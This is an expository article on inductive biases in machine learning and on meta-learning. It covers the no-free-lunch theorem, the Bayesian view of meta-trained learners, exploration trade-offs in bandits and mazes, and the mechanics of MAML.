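# Inductive biases, and whether a learned learner can be steered toward lifelong adaptation

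## What an inductive bias is, and how one can be learned

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system arrive at one general rule rather than another when both fit its data equally well. For example, many rules can correctly sort a finite set of cat and dog photographs but disagree about the next one, so a system trained on those photographs needs an inductive bias to select a rule. Engineers usually set this bias by hand when they choose a type of model and a training procedure. They can also train it by using a slow outer process, run over many tasks, to shape a system that then does its own learning within each task.

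Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* gives the standard definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). The instances are the examples the system learns from. A bias in this sense need not be a fault. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) contrasts a newborn gazelle, which relies heavily on inductive bias to run shortly after birth, with a robot that relies on data to work out by trial and error how to move its joints.

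### Why no learner can do without one

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to illustrate why a learner needs a bias. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and the learner must predict from these features whether it tastes good. The three features allow 2³ = 8 different bowls. A rule labels each of the eight "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

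Suppose someone has tasted five of the eight (Sterkenburg and Grünwald work with six). Two were hot and did not smell, and those were tasty. The other three were cold, one of them smelly, and none of those was any good. Of the 256 rules, 248 conflict with at least one tasting. The remaining 8 agree on all five bowls and differ on the three that nobody has tasted (T for tasty, N for not):

| Untasted bowl | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Rule 7 | Rule 8 |
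|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, bright, smelly | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | N |
| hot, dull, smelly | T | T | N | N | T | T | N | N |
| cold, bright, smelly | T | N | T | N | T | N | T | N |

Rule 2 is "tasty if hot", and rule 8 is "tasty if hot and not smelly". Most people would pick rule 2 because it uses only one feature, but the five tastings support rule 8 equally well. Each row has four T's and four N's, so if the eight rules are equally likely, any guess about an untasted bowl has a 50% chance of being right. A learner that follows rule 2 gets all three untasted bowls right if rule 2 is true, two right under three of the other rules, one right under three more, and none right under rule 7, which gives all three the opposite label. That makes 12 correct guesses out of 24, and a learner that reverses every guess also gets 12. Without some basis for choosing among the eight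 rules, a learner can only repeat the five labels it was given.

Wolpert (1996) proved the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Averaged with equal weight over every possible labelling of the inputs, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside their training data. Cross-validation, the common practice of choosing among methods by their error on held-back data, therefore does no better on average than choosing the method with the largest error on that data. The theorem depends on scoring each guess as right or wrong. Wolpert found that when the size of an error counts, as it does with squared error, some algorithms do have an a priori advantage.

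The theorem's equal weighting amounts to assuming that the next bowl is still a coin toss, however many one has tasted, so the theorem does not show that all learners are equally good in the actual world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified that assumption. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no weighting, that any algorithm working from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

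Evidence also suggests that real data are very different from the theorem's average case. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A random string of bits has at most about a 1 in 524,000 chance of being compressible by 20 bits or more. Yet they could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried, including tables unrelated to images, well below their raw length. They also found that language models assign higher probability to sequences that short programs generate, even when the models' weights are random and untrained. A bias toward simplicity suits simple data, which would explain why a few general designs work on so many problems.

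This is an observation about the data people have seen so far, and it cannot prove that the next problem will be simple too. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that we can show a method works well relative to a chosen class of rules, but that no class of rules has an absolute justification.

### Where a neural network's biases come from

A neural network's inductive biases come from its architecture, its starting weights, its update rule, its data and its objective.

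The effect of architecture is easy to see when everything else stays the same. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network to classify 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each, then tested them on new examples. All the networks started from random weights and were trained for up to 200 steps with the same update rule. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, reached 74% accuracy. A multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in assumption about how the pixels relate to each other, reached 29%, and a transformer, the design behind current language models, reached 12%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

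The update rule, or optimizer, is the formula that turns errors into changes to a network's weights. People mostly judge it by speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that it also determines what kind of solution training reaches, because a network's error surface has many low points and different rules take different paths across it. They trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed order. With Shampoo, an optimizer that takes into account how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others, the network had better average performance over the three tasks than with two common optimizers that do not, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions, even from an identical starting point. Training on each task stopped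 when its test error was lowest, so Pascanu and colleagues credit the difference to less forgetting of the earlier tasks. They describe these small experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method, which seems right.

Standard test scores can fail to reveal this kind of bias. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series, where the signal is weak, the optimizer determines which of several near-optimal functions the network learns, even when their test errors are statistically indistinguishable.

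Data belongs in the list because what a system learned earlier acts as a bias when it meets something new. Mitchell's definition excludes consistency with the data, but only the data of the current task. Griffiths describes evolution as a kind of pre-training that lets people learn from few examples. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If it includes a penalty on large weights, for instance, functions that would otherwise score the same can get different scores.

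A network's bias is hard to read off its design because all of these influences interact. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits* (Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham, 2023) measures it from the outside, using a second network that assigns labels to a set of inputs. The network under study trains on about 30 of the labelled inputs and then predicts the labels of others. The labelling network is trained to reduce the error in those predictions, so it gradually finds labels that the network under study generalises easily, and these labels describe the bias. For linear regression, the method recovered labels that a straight line can separate, as theory predicts, and for a small ordinary network it found smooth functions. The labelling network needs a term that forces its labels to spread out between −1 and 1, because otherwise it usually gives every input the same label, which is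 trivially easy to learn. Someone must also interpret the function that the method returns, which is difficult for inputs such as images.

### Training the bias

If a bias determines what a system can learn from little data, a natural next step is to learn the bias itself from experience. A program with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn any concept the language cannot express. To address this, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) proposed a framework for extending the language automatically in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*. Gordon and desJardins later described any such change of bias as a search among biases, one level above the search among rules.

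Current work does this search with two nested loops. The inner loop is the learning that happens within one task or one lifetime. The outer loop is slower training across many tasks, and it adjusts how the inner loop learns. The product is a learned learner, a system whose way of learning itself came out of training. In notation close to that of Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Limited Samples*, and of Bencomo and colleagues, the outer loop looks for

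$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau)}\big[\,L_{\tau}^{\text{test}}(\phi_{\tau})\,\big], \qquad \text{where } \phi_{\tau} = A_{\theta}(D_{\tau}^{\text{train}}).$$

Here τ (tau) is a single task, and p(τ) is the task distribution, which sets how often the outer loop draws each task. D with the superscript "train" is the data the learner receives for task τ. A is the inner loop, a procedure that takes those data and returns an adapted model, φ (phi). The meta-parameters θ (theta) are everything about the procedure that the outer loop can adjust, such as the starting weights or the size of each update. L with the superscript "test" is the adapted model's loss, or error, on examples of the same task that the inner loop did not use. The symbol 𝔼 averages that loss over tasks, and "arg min" selects θ*, the meta-parameters that give the lowest average loss after adaptation.

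The inner loop can adapt a model by changing its weights, which is called in-weights learning. With in-context learning, the trained weights stay fixed and the system adapts through its activations or a memory, as a language model does when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

This differs from ordinary training on many tasks at once because performance is measured after the inner loop has done its learning. Joint training produces a single model meant to do well on all the tasks, and Chen and colleagues note that such a model may adapt poorly to a new task because it wasn't trained to adapt. In the two-level version, each task gets its own model, and the tasks share only θ, which Chen and colleagues call a "shared inductive bias".

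Bencomo and colleagues ran a version of this with a setting much like the oatmeal. Their objects had four two-valued features, which makes 16 objects, and the learner saw a handful of them labelled according to a hidden concept such as "feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1". Five different labelled objects leave 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules that fit. The inner loop took a single step,

$$\phi_{\tau} = w - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\tau}^{\text{train}}(w),$$

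in which w is the vector of starting weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the labelled objects, and α (alpha) holds a separate step size and direction for every weight, which ⊙ multiplies in one by one. The outer loop learned both w and α. With five labelled examples, networks that took one ordinary step from random weights scored between 50% and 53%, which is guessing. After 200 steps they reached 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture. The networks with trained starting points reached 82% to 86% in one step, and the differences between architectures had mostly gone.

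### The outer loop has biases of its own

Those networks did well because the outer loop had fitted their starting weights to the grammar that generated the hidden concepts. The same grammar supplied the concepts for both meta-training (running the outer loop) and meta-testing (measuring how the finished learner copes with new tasks). In Bayesian terms, the outer loop had fitted a prior.

The outer loop is therefore a learner too, with a limited number of tasks as its examples. Many settings of θ do equally well on those tasks but differ on others, just as the eight rules differ on the untasted bowls. Something other than the scores has to break these ties, and the candidates are again choices that people make: which tasks to include, which parts of the learner θ covers, which update rule the outer loop uses, how the test loss counts errors, and how long the training lifetime is, meaning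 the number of inner-loop steps over which the outer loop scores the learner. Wolpert tried to defend his equal weighting of labellings by moving up a level and averaging over possible weightings, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the same worry applies there. Training a bias instead of writing it runs into a similar regress, because the designer still has to make choices one level up.

A second experiment by Bencomo and colleagues suggests how much a learned bias can hurt on unfamiliar tasks. The task was to infer a function that gives the remainder after dividing by some number m, using noisy samples. The outer loop trained on values of m from 1 to 20, and the resulting learners handled these almost perfectly, with mean squared errors below 0.3. On values from 21 to 40, the errors were all above 50. One network kept fitting curves like those from its training, although the new samples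 clearly didn't match them. In all 21 combinations of architecture, input format and sample size, networks that never went through an outer loop and took ten ordinary steps from random weights had a lower error on the unfamiliar values than networks that took one step from the trained start. The comparison slightly favors the random starts because they got more steps. Still, a strong bias that fits the wrong tasks may well be worse than a weak one.

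There is still a practical reason to train a bias, because someone who cannot write down what makes a person quick to learn new alphabets may be able to collect alphabets to train on.

### What lifelong adaptation consists of

In the formula above, the learner returns to θ at the start of every task and carries nothing over from the last one. Lifelong adaptation requires learning new things indefinitely while keeping what is still useful from before. The formula can accommodate this if τ stands for a whole sequence of tasks and L for the loss over that sequence. But the loss then combines several abilities into a single number. A learner can have one of these abilities without the others, and three of them can be measured separately.

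Retention is how much of an old skill remains. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j just after the learner has finished task i, then a(n, j) − a(j, j) is the change in accuracy on task j between first learning it and finishing all n tasks. The average of this change over the earlier tasks is called backward transfer. It is negative when later learning has, on average, lowered accuracy on those tasks. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when learning a later task wipes out an earlier skill.

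Plasticity is the ability to keep learning from new data. One can measure it by comparing a(i, i) with the accuracy of a fresh network of the same design trained on the same task and data. If the long-lived learner falls behind as i grows, it is losing plasticity.

Forward transfer is how much better a learner does on a new task, or how many fewer examples it needs, because of what it learned before. Pascanu and colleagues observe that the literature uses the term for both plasticity and fast adaptation. The choice of tasks helps to separate the two. If a task is unrelated to anything earlier, the learner has nothing to reuse, so doing worse than a fresh network suggests that it has lost plasticity. An advantage over the fresh network on a related task suggests reuse.

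Two trivial learners show why all three matter. A network that stops changing after its first task has perfect retention but no plasticity. A network that resets its weights before each new task is as plastic as a fresh one, but it retains nothing, so it has nothing to reuse.

### Shortcuts

An outer loop can only reward what it measures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) brought the term "shortcut" into wide use for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. For a learned learner, a shortcut is a solution that scores well on the outer objective without having the learning property the designer wanted. The labelling network that gave every input the same label had found a shortcut, because it achieved an excellent score with labels that carried no information about the network under study.

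*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that is harder to spot. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it was accurate even for systems it had not seen. Researchers hope that a model trained this way will also learn the mechanics behind the orbits, and so learn related physics quickly. To test this, Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on a small dataset of gravitational forces and examined its predictions for the rest. A learner with a bias toward Newtonian mechanics should have recovered Newton's law. Instead, the model predicted forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions was nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. They conclude that the model behaves as if it had "task-specific heuristics that fail to generalize". Its original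 training rewarded only accurate positions, so it could succeed with such shortcuts. They also found that models with a bias closer to the true structure did better on new tasks that depend on that structure.

A learner that scores well during meta-training may be the one the designer wanted or one that relies on a shortcut, just as five tastings fit both rule 2 and rule 8. To tell which it is, designers have to test it where the two would behave differently, either on tasks from outside the task distribution or well past the end of the training lifetime. The second test is the hard one for lifelong adaptation, because every outer loop stops scoring at some point and the learner is supposed to keep adapting. The question is whether designers can steer a learned learner toward lifelong adaptation through its starting weights, update rule, memory, training tasks and objective, and how often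 they instead get a shortcut that lasts only as long as the scoring did.

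## What outer-loop training rewards, and when it rewards not learning

Even an outer loop that works perfectly only produces the learner with the best average score on its training tasks. In theory, if that learner adapts in context, it behaves like a Bayesian statistician whose prior probability for each task matches how likely the task was in training. In some settings the ideal learner does not learn at all, because learning would lose more score than it gains within the training lifetime.

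### Two ideal coin predictors

Suppose an outer loop trains a network to predict coin tosses. In each episode, it picks a coin without revealing the coin's bias (probability of heads), asks the network to predict each toss, and scores the predictions. It clears the network's memory between episodes. A "wide" network trains on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, while a "narrow" network trains only on coins with a bias of 0.4 or 0.6, both equally likely.

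In 1,000 episodes of the wide training, about 250 begin with three heads, and about 200 of those continue with a fourth. The best prediction after three heads is therefore 200/250, or 0.80. In 1,000 episodes of the narrow training, about 140 begin with three heads and about 78 of those continue with a fourth, so the best prediction is about 0.55. Both networks can learn these predictions from the frequencies in their training data, without anyone programming probability theory into them.

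For the wide network, the ideal prediction after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. For the narrow network, it is 0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q, where q is the probability that the hidden coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds that it is this coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5.

| Heads in a row so far | Wide training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
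| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.554 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.597 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.600 |

The narrow learner never goes above 0.6, however many heads follow. It adapts to the tosses, but only by choosing between the two coins it trained on.

### Why training leads to Bayesian behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why the same thing happens with other sets of tasks. The outer loop never tells the network which task it is in, so the data in an episode look like data from a mixture of all the tasks, weighted by how often the outer loop draws them. After the observations x₁ to xₜ₋₁, written x with the subscript "<t", the next observation has the probability

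$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x_{<t})\; P(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t}).$$

The last factor is the prediction one would make if one knew the task was τ. The factor before it is the posterior, the probability of task τ given the data so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(τ) times the probability of those data under τ. The task distribution p(τ) therefore serves as the prior, the belief a Bayesian holds before seeing any data. In the oatmeal example, an outer loop would break the tie between the eight rules by weighting each rule in proportion to how often it came up in training.

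The usual training loss for such a predictor is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write the extra loss of any other predictor π (pi) as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(x_{1:n})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(x_{1:n})\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi) \;\ge\; 0.$$

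The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. Reducing the average loss therefore brings the network's predictions closer to the Bayesian ones by this measure.

The argument holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", but it seems nearly true on small problems. They trained an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, on sequences of ten coin tosses. A Bayesian predictor only needs to count heads and tails, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should lead to the same memory. When they plotted the network's memory states, the states formed nearly the same grid as the counts would.

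*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison more systematic by using fourteen tasks with known ideal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and in the other four the network chose between two slot-machine arms. After training on 20-step episodes, the networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents, and in the plotted examples they continued to do so up to step 30.

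They also tested whether the networks compute their answers in a similar way to the Bayesian agent. For each task they fitted a translator from the network's memory states to the Bayesian agent's. The outputs the Bayesian agent produced from the translated states nearly matched the network's. Translating in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the network stores more than it needs, such as the order of past tosses. The match in outputs is more convincing than the similarity between memory states, which is weak evidence by itself because untrained networks often did about as well on that measure.

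All fourteen tasks are simple enough to have known ideal solutions, and ten extra steps is a mild test of whether performance lasts. Ortega and colleagues warn that a network's behaviour in memory states it never reached during training depends on how well it happens to generalise, which matters especially for sequences longer than those in training.

### What limited training adds to the error

An outer loop sees only a limited number of tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, work out what this costs. Their learner sees example inputs and outputs of an unknown function and has to predict the function's value at a new input. They split its expected squared error into two parts:

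$$\text{risk} = \text{Bayes Gap} + \text{Posterior Variance}.$$

The Bayes Gap is the average squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the ideal Bayesian's. The Posterior Variance is the error the ideal Bayesian still makes because the examples don't fully determine the function. For example, when a learner trained on coins of every bias estimates a new coin's bias, the Posterior Variance after n tosses is 1/(6(n + 2)), whatever network it uses. More outer-loop training can shrink the Bayes Gap but not the Posterior Variance, which shrinks only with more examples from the task at hand.

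The split itself is a classical identity and holds for any model. What Wakayama and Suzuki add is a bound on the Bayes Gap for a finite amount of training. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

N is the number of training episodes, each with its own function, and p is the number of examples per episode. Each example has dimension d, and the model computes m features of it. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the ideal prediction changes with the examples. More features let the model imitate the Bayesian predictor more closely, but they need more data to fit. The last term depends only on N, which suggests that longer episodes cannot fully make up for having few tasks.

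They also prove that when training mixes several types of task, the probability the ideal learner assigns to the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples. In their experiments, a transformer with GPT-2's architecture, trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions, often needed only about three examples to identify the type. After that, its error was close to that of a Bayesian learner given the type from the start.

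The technical assumptions are that the functions and inputs are bounded, the order of the examples carries no information, and the number of task types is finite. The bound on the Bayes Gap also applies only to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, although the GPT-2 experiments showed similar trends.

Two other assumptions matter more for lifelong adaptation: test tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks, and the learner never sees more than p examples of a task. Wakayama and Suzuki show that when the inputs shift but the tasks stay the same, the Bayes Gap changes at most in proportion to the size of the shift. But their results don't cover unfamiliar tasks or lifetimes longer than the training lifetime.

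### Adaptation outside the training range

The coins show how the ideal learner handles an unfamiliar task. With a coin of bias 0.9, the wide learner's prediction approaches 0.9. The narrow learner becomes almost certain that it has the 0.6 coin, and its prediction settles at 0.6. More tosses make this worse by increasing its certainty. After 1,000 tosses, the narrow learner's total log loss is more than 300 bits higher than that of someone who knows the bias. The networks in Bencomo and colleagues' remainder task seem to have failed in much the same way.

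Narrow training has an advantage inside its range. Ortega and colleagues show that on a task τ that occurs in training with probability p(τ), the ideal learner's total extra log loss is at most log₂(1/p(τ)) bits, however long the episode. Each of the two coins has probability 1/2, so the narrow learner loses at most one bit on the 0.6 coin. The wide learner loses about four bits over 1,000 tosses of that coin, and its loss keeps growing slowly. For a task that never occurs in training, p(τ) is zero, so the bound is infinite and provides no guarantee.

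A designer who isn't sure which tasks will come up should therefore probably prefer the wide range. It adds a few bits of loss on familiar coins, compared with the hundreds that a narrow range adds on an unfamiliar one.

Sometimes the context cannot steer a learner even to a target made up entirely of familiar tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias and then looked for a prefix, a short sequence placed before the tosses, that would adapt them to a new target. When the target was a single coin of bias 0.2, a prefix of six tuned vectors gave near-ideal predictions. When the target was a coin of bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, no prefix gave ideal predictions, although changing the weights worked. The prefixes failed because evidence about a coin narrows the network's distribution over possible biases to a single peak, and this target needs two.

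They conclude that context alone may also fail on a task that needs behaviour unlike anything in training, and that in-weights learning is then necessary. It is hard to say which tasks those are for a large language model, because its training distribution is known only implicitly.

Ideal learners can also become too slow to adapt to tasks within their range. The wide learner was trained on coins whose bias never changes during an episode. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, it predicts heads with probability 0.90. If the coin's bias then switches to 0.1, the learner needs about another 1,000 tosses before its prediction falls below 0.5, whereas a fresh learner would usually need only one. This loss of plasticity follows from correct inference about a world in which a coin's bias never changes.

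If coins change during training, the ideal learner allows for changes. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks were trained on such data and also had to infer when the source had changed. Their predictions came close to the ideal. So a designer who wants a learner to keep adapting has to train it on episodes that require it to.

### When exploring costs more than it returns

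A coin predictor sees every toss whatever it predicts, but an agent that has to act may need to give up some reward to find anything out. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) analyses a very simple case, a two-armed bandit, or slot machine with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random amount around a mean μ (mu), which stays the same for a lifetime of T pulls. Each lifetime has a new μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, and each payout has noise with standard deviation σₗ. The uncertain arm pays less on average, but in some lifetimes it is the better arm, and the agent can find out only by pulling it.

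Lange and Sprekeler treat σₚ as the diversity of the tasks and σₗ as the difficulty of learning one. They consider agents that pull the uncertain arm n times, estimate its mean, and then use whichever arm looks better for the remaining T − n pulls. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^{*} = \arg\max_{n}\;\Big[-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,P(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big]\Big].$$

The term −n appears because each exploratory pull earns −1 on average. Afterwards the agent earns μ per pull if its estimate, written with a hat, is above zero, and nothing otherwise. P is the probability, for a given μ, that the estimate comes out above zero. The estimate itself combines the prior mean of −1 with the average payout seen so far, r̄:

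$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^{2} + n\,\bar{r}/\sigma_l^{2}}{1/\sigma_p^{2} + n/\sigma_l^{2}}.$$

If σₚ is 1 and σₗ is 3, a single payout must exceed 9 to raise the estimate above zero. A single pull loses 1 on average and almost never changes what the agent does next.

Lange and Sprekeler evaluated the formula for many values of σₚ and σₗ and found a sharp boundary between those where the best agent explores and then chooses, and those where n* is zero. When n* is zero, the best agent always takes the arm that pays 0. Not exploring can be best because the uncertain arm is so rarely better, or because the payouts are too noisy for the agent to learn enough in the time it has. With a longer lifetime, exploring becomes best for more of these values.

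The lifetime's effect is easiest to see without noise, when one pull reveals μ exactly. The formula then reduces to comparing the average loss of 1 from that pull with (T − 1) times the average of μ, counting negative values as zero. The figures below are calculated from the formula and do not come from Lange and Sprekeler.

| Spread of means, σₚ | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Average gain per later pull | Shortest lifetime in which one exploratory pull pays |
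|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 14 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.40 | 4 |

Noise lengthens the shortest lifetime in which exploring is worthwhile. With a spread of 1, that lifetime rises from 14 pulls to 41 when σₗ is 1, and to 368 when σₗ is 3. In the 368-pull case, the agent has to use nine of the pulls to explore.

The formula assumes that the agent commits to n in advance. A fully ideal agent could stop early after a terrible payout, so it would do at least as well, and exploring would be worthwhile in somewhat more cases than the formula indicates. Without noise, the formula also holds for the ideal agent, because there is nothing left to learn after one pull.

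### Networks on both sides of the boundary

Lange and Sprekeler then trained LSTM networks on the same grid of values to see whether ordinary outer-loop training would find the boundary. At each step the network received its previous action, the resulting payout and the time. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits where μ was always −1, which made the uncertain arm the worse one.

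The trained networks explored roughly where the formula predicted, and the boundary between exploring and not exploring moved with the lifetime as expected. In a network from the exploring side of the boundary, the memory settled into one of two regions, depending on which arm was better. In a network from the other side, the memory settled into the same region every time, and the network chose the arm with a reward of 0 even when the other arm was better.

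Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points, on settings just inside the boundary of the region where exploring is best. Some networks never pulled the uncertain arm, while the rest explored, but by widely varying amounts. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly.

The formula suggests why this happens. With a spread of 1, noise of 3 and a lifetime of 400, it gives an average return of 0 for never exploring, about -1.5 for exploring twice, and about 0.9 for exploring ten times. An outer loop improves a network by small steps, so if the network explores only a little, the nearest improvement is to stop exploring. These non-exploring networks are training failures, because a better strategy existed and training missed it. The failure is hard to notice from the score, since the better strategy earns only slightly more at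 these settings. For the same reason, averaging over many training runs can hide that some of the networks don't learn at all.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports a more general version of this failure. Leading methods that train an agent on its total reward fail when exploring means giving up immediate reward, even on simple bandits. The paper proposes training one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combining them. This may help when exploration would increase total reward but the agent fails to learn it. It cannot help when the lifetime is too short for the agent to recover the reward it gives up by exploring.

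### A maze with three strategies

A bandit with one uncertain arm allows only two sensible strategies, so Lange and Sprekeler also built a six-by-six grid maze. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and cannot see where the rewards are. A small reward is always in the same place. A medium reward can be in any of 5 places and a large one in any of 11 places farther away, and both stay where they are for one lifetime. After collecting a reward, the agent returns to the start, so once it has found a good reward it can go back to it repeatedly.

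Lange and Sprekeler trained agents on mazes from the same distribution but with different lifetimes, and the training lifetime determined which strategy the agents learned. With a short lifetime, they walked to the small reward repeatedly and did not explore. With a longer one, they searched for the medium reward and then exploited it. With the longest lifetimes, they searched for the large reward and, once they had found it, took a more direct route back each time. Their example agents had training lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps.

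The agents that explored could also switch to the small reward nearby when too few steps remained to reach the one they had been using. This makes sense for an agent with a fixed lifetime, but it is no use to one meant to keep adapting indefinitely.

When Lange and Sprekeler tested agents on lifetimes other than the one they were trained on, the strategies transferred poorly. Reward per step fell as the test lifetime got further from the training lifetime, whether it was longer or shorter. An agent trained for a short lifetime would probably keep collecting the small reward even when it had time to find a better one, while an agent trained for a long lifetime would probably spend a short one searching. Because the networks also receive the time as an input, some of the drop may come from time values they never saw in training.

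### What this means for a designer

An agent that never explores is a shortcut if the designer wanted one that does, but on the side of the boundary where training rewards not learning, it is also the exact optimum of the objective. With a spread of 0.5, no noise and a lifetime of 100 pulls, exploring once would lower the average reward by about 0.58. A larger network, a better optimizer or more training would only make the agent more reliable at not exploring. Memorising the training tasks is different, because it works only while those tasks keep coming up.

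The loss appears when the agent runs longer than its training lifetime. Over 10,000 pulls, exploring once would gain about 41 on average, but the agent trained for 100 pulls doesn't explore and misses this gain. The designer could not have detected the problem from the agent's training score.

To get an agent that learns, then, the designer has to change the objective until learning is the best way to score well. Ortega and colleagues ask what property a set of tasks must have for the trained strategy to have a given capability, and they know of no adequate formal language for answering this. The bandit gives a partial answer for exploration, which the designer can encourage by lengthening the training lifetime, widening the range of tasks, or leaving the exploratory pulls out of the score. If the first pull didn't count toward the score, exploring would raise the expected score in the noise-free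 bandit for any lifetime of two pulls or more.

An average can also hide poor performance on rare tasks that the designer cares about. With a spread of 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in 2.3% of lifetimes, and an agent trained for 100 pulls does badly in all of them because they hardly affect its average. Ortega and colleagues suggest changing how often tasks occur according to how well the learner does on them, which could give rare tasks more weight.

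Longer lifetimes also have drawbacks. Ortega and colleagues point out that the number of different histories a learner must handle grows exponentially with episode length in the worst case. Designers of learned optimizers have a similar reason to score only short training runs. Long lifetimes can also conflict with the need for safety or speed. Lange and Sprekeler give the example of a robot that should adapt quickly to avoid damaging itself. Training it for a short horizon encourages quick adaptation but also pushes it toward fixed habits that explore too little to find the best behaviour.

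Reinforcement learning designers commonly discount later rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones, which can make a long lifetime effectively short. For Mikulik and colleagues' bandit agents, each reward counted 5% less than the one before it. At that rate, all future pulls together are worth only 19 present ones, even over an infinite lifetime. With a spread of 0.5, an exploratory pull needs 236 later pulls to be worthwhile, so the ideal agent would never explore.

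A changing environment has a similar effect. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that the time for which conditions stay roughly the same then acts as the lifetime. Suppose the uncertain arm gets a new, unrelated mean every 50 pulls. With a spread of 0.5 and no noise, each exploratory pull loses 1 on average, and its result earns back only about 0.2 before the mean changes. An agent in that environment would therefore be right never to learn which arm is better, even if it lived forever.

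## Learning the starting weights

The simplest thing for an outer loop to train is the inner loop's starting weights, because the inner loop can then remain ordinary gradient descent. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced the best-known method, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It works with any network that learns by gradient descent and can produce networks that learn a new task from a handful of examples. Later experiments suggest that these networks often learn quickly for a different reason than their designers had in mind.

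### How MAML works

One round of the outer loop has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task, copy the starting weights w and take one or a few gradient steps on a few examples. This gives the adapted weights φ.
3. Measure the loss of φ on fresh examples of the same task.
4. Add up these losses, work out how the total would change if w changed slightly, and move w in the direction that lowers it. Then discard the copies.

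With a single inner step, the update in the last step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \beta\,\nabla_w \sum_{\tau} L_{\tau}^{\text{test}}(\phi_{\tau}), \qquad \text{where } \phi_{\tau} = w - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\tau}^{\text{train}}(w).$$

Here α is the size of the inner step and β (beta) is the size of the outer one. The loss depends on φ, but the outer loop can only change w, so the gradient has to pass back through the inner step. By the chain rule,

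$$\nabla_w L_{\tau}^{\text{test}}(\phi_{\tau}) = \big(I - \alpha\,\nabla^{2} L_{\tau}^{\text{train}}(w)\big)\,\nabla L_{\tau}^{\text{test}}(\phi_{\tau}).$$

The symbol ∇² stands for the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves, and I is the identity matrix. The bracket describes how much of a small change in w remains after the inner step. With a suitable step size, the inner step cancels most of the change in directions where the loss curves sharply, so the starting point matters little in those directions.

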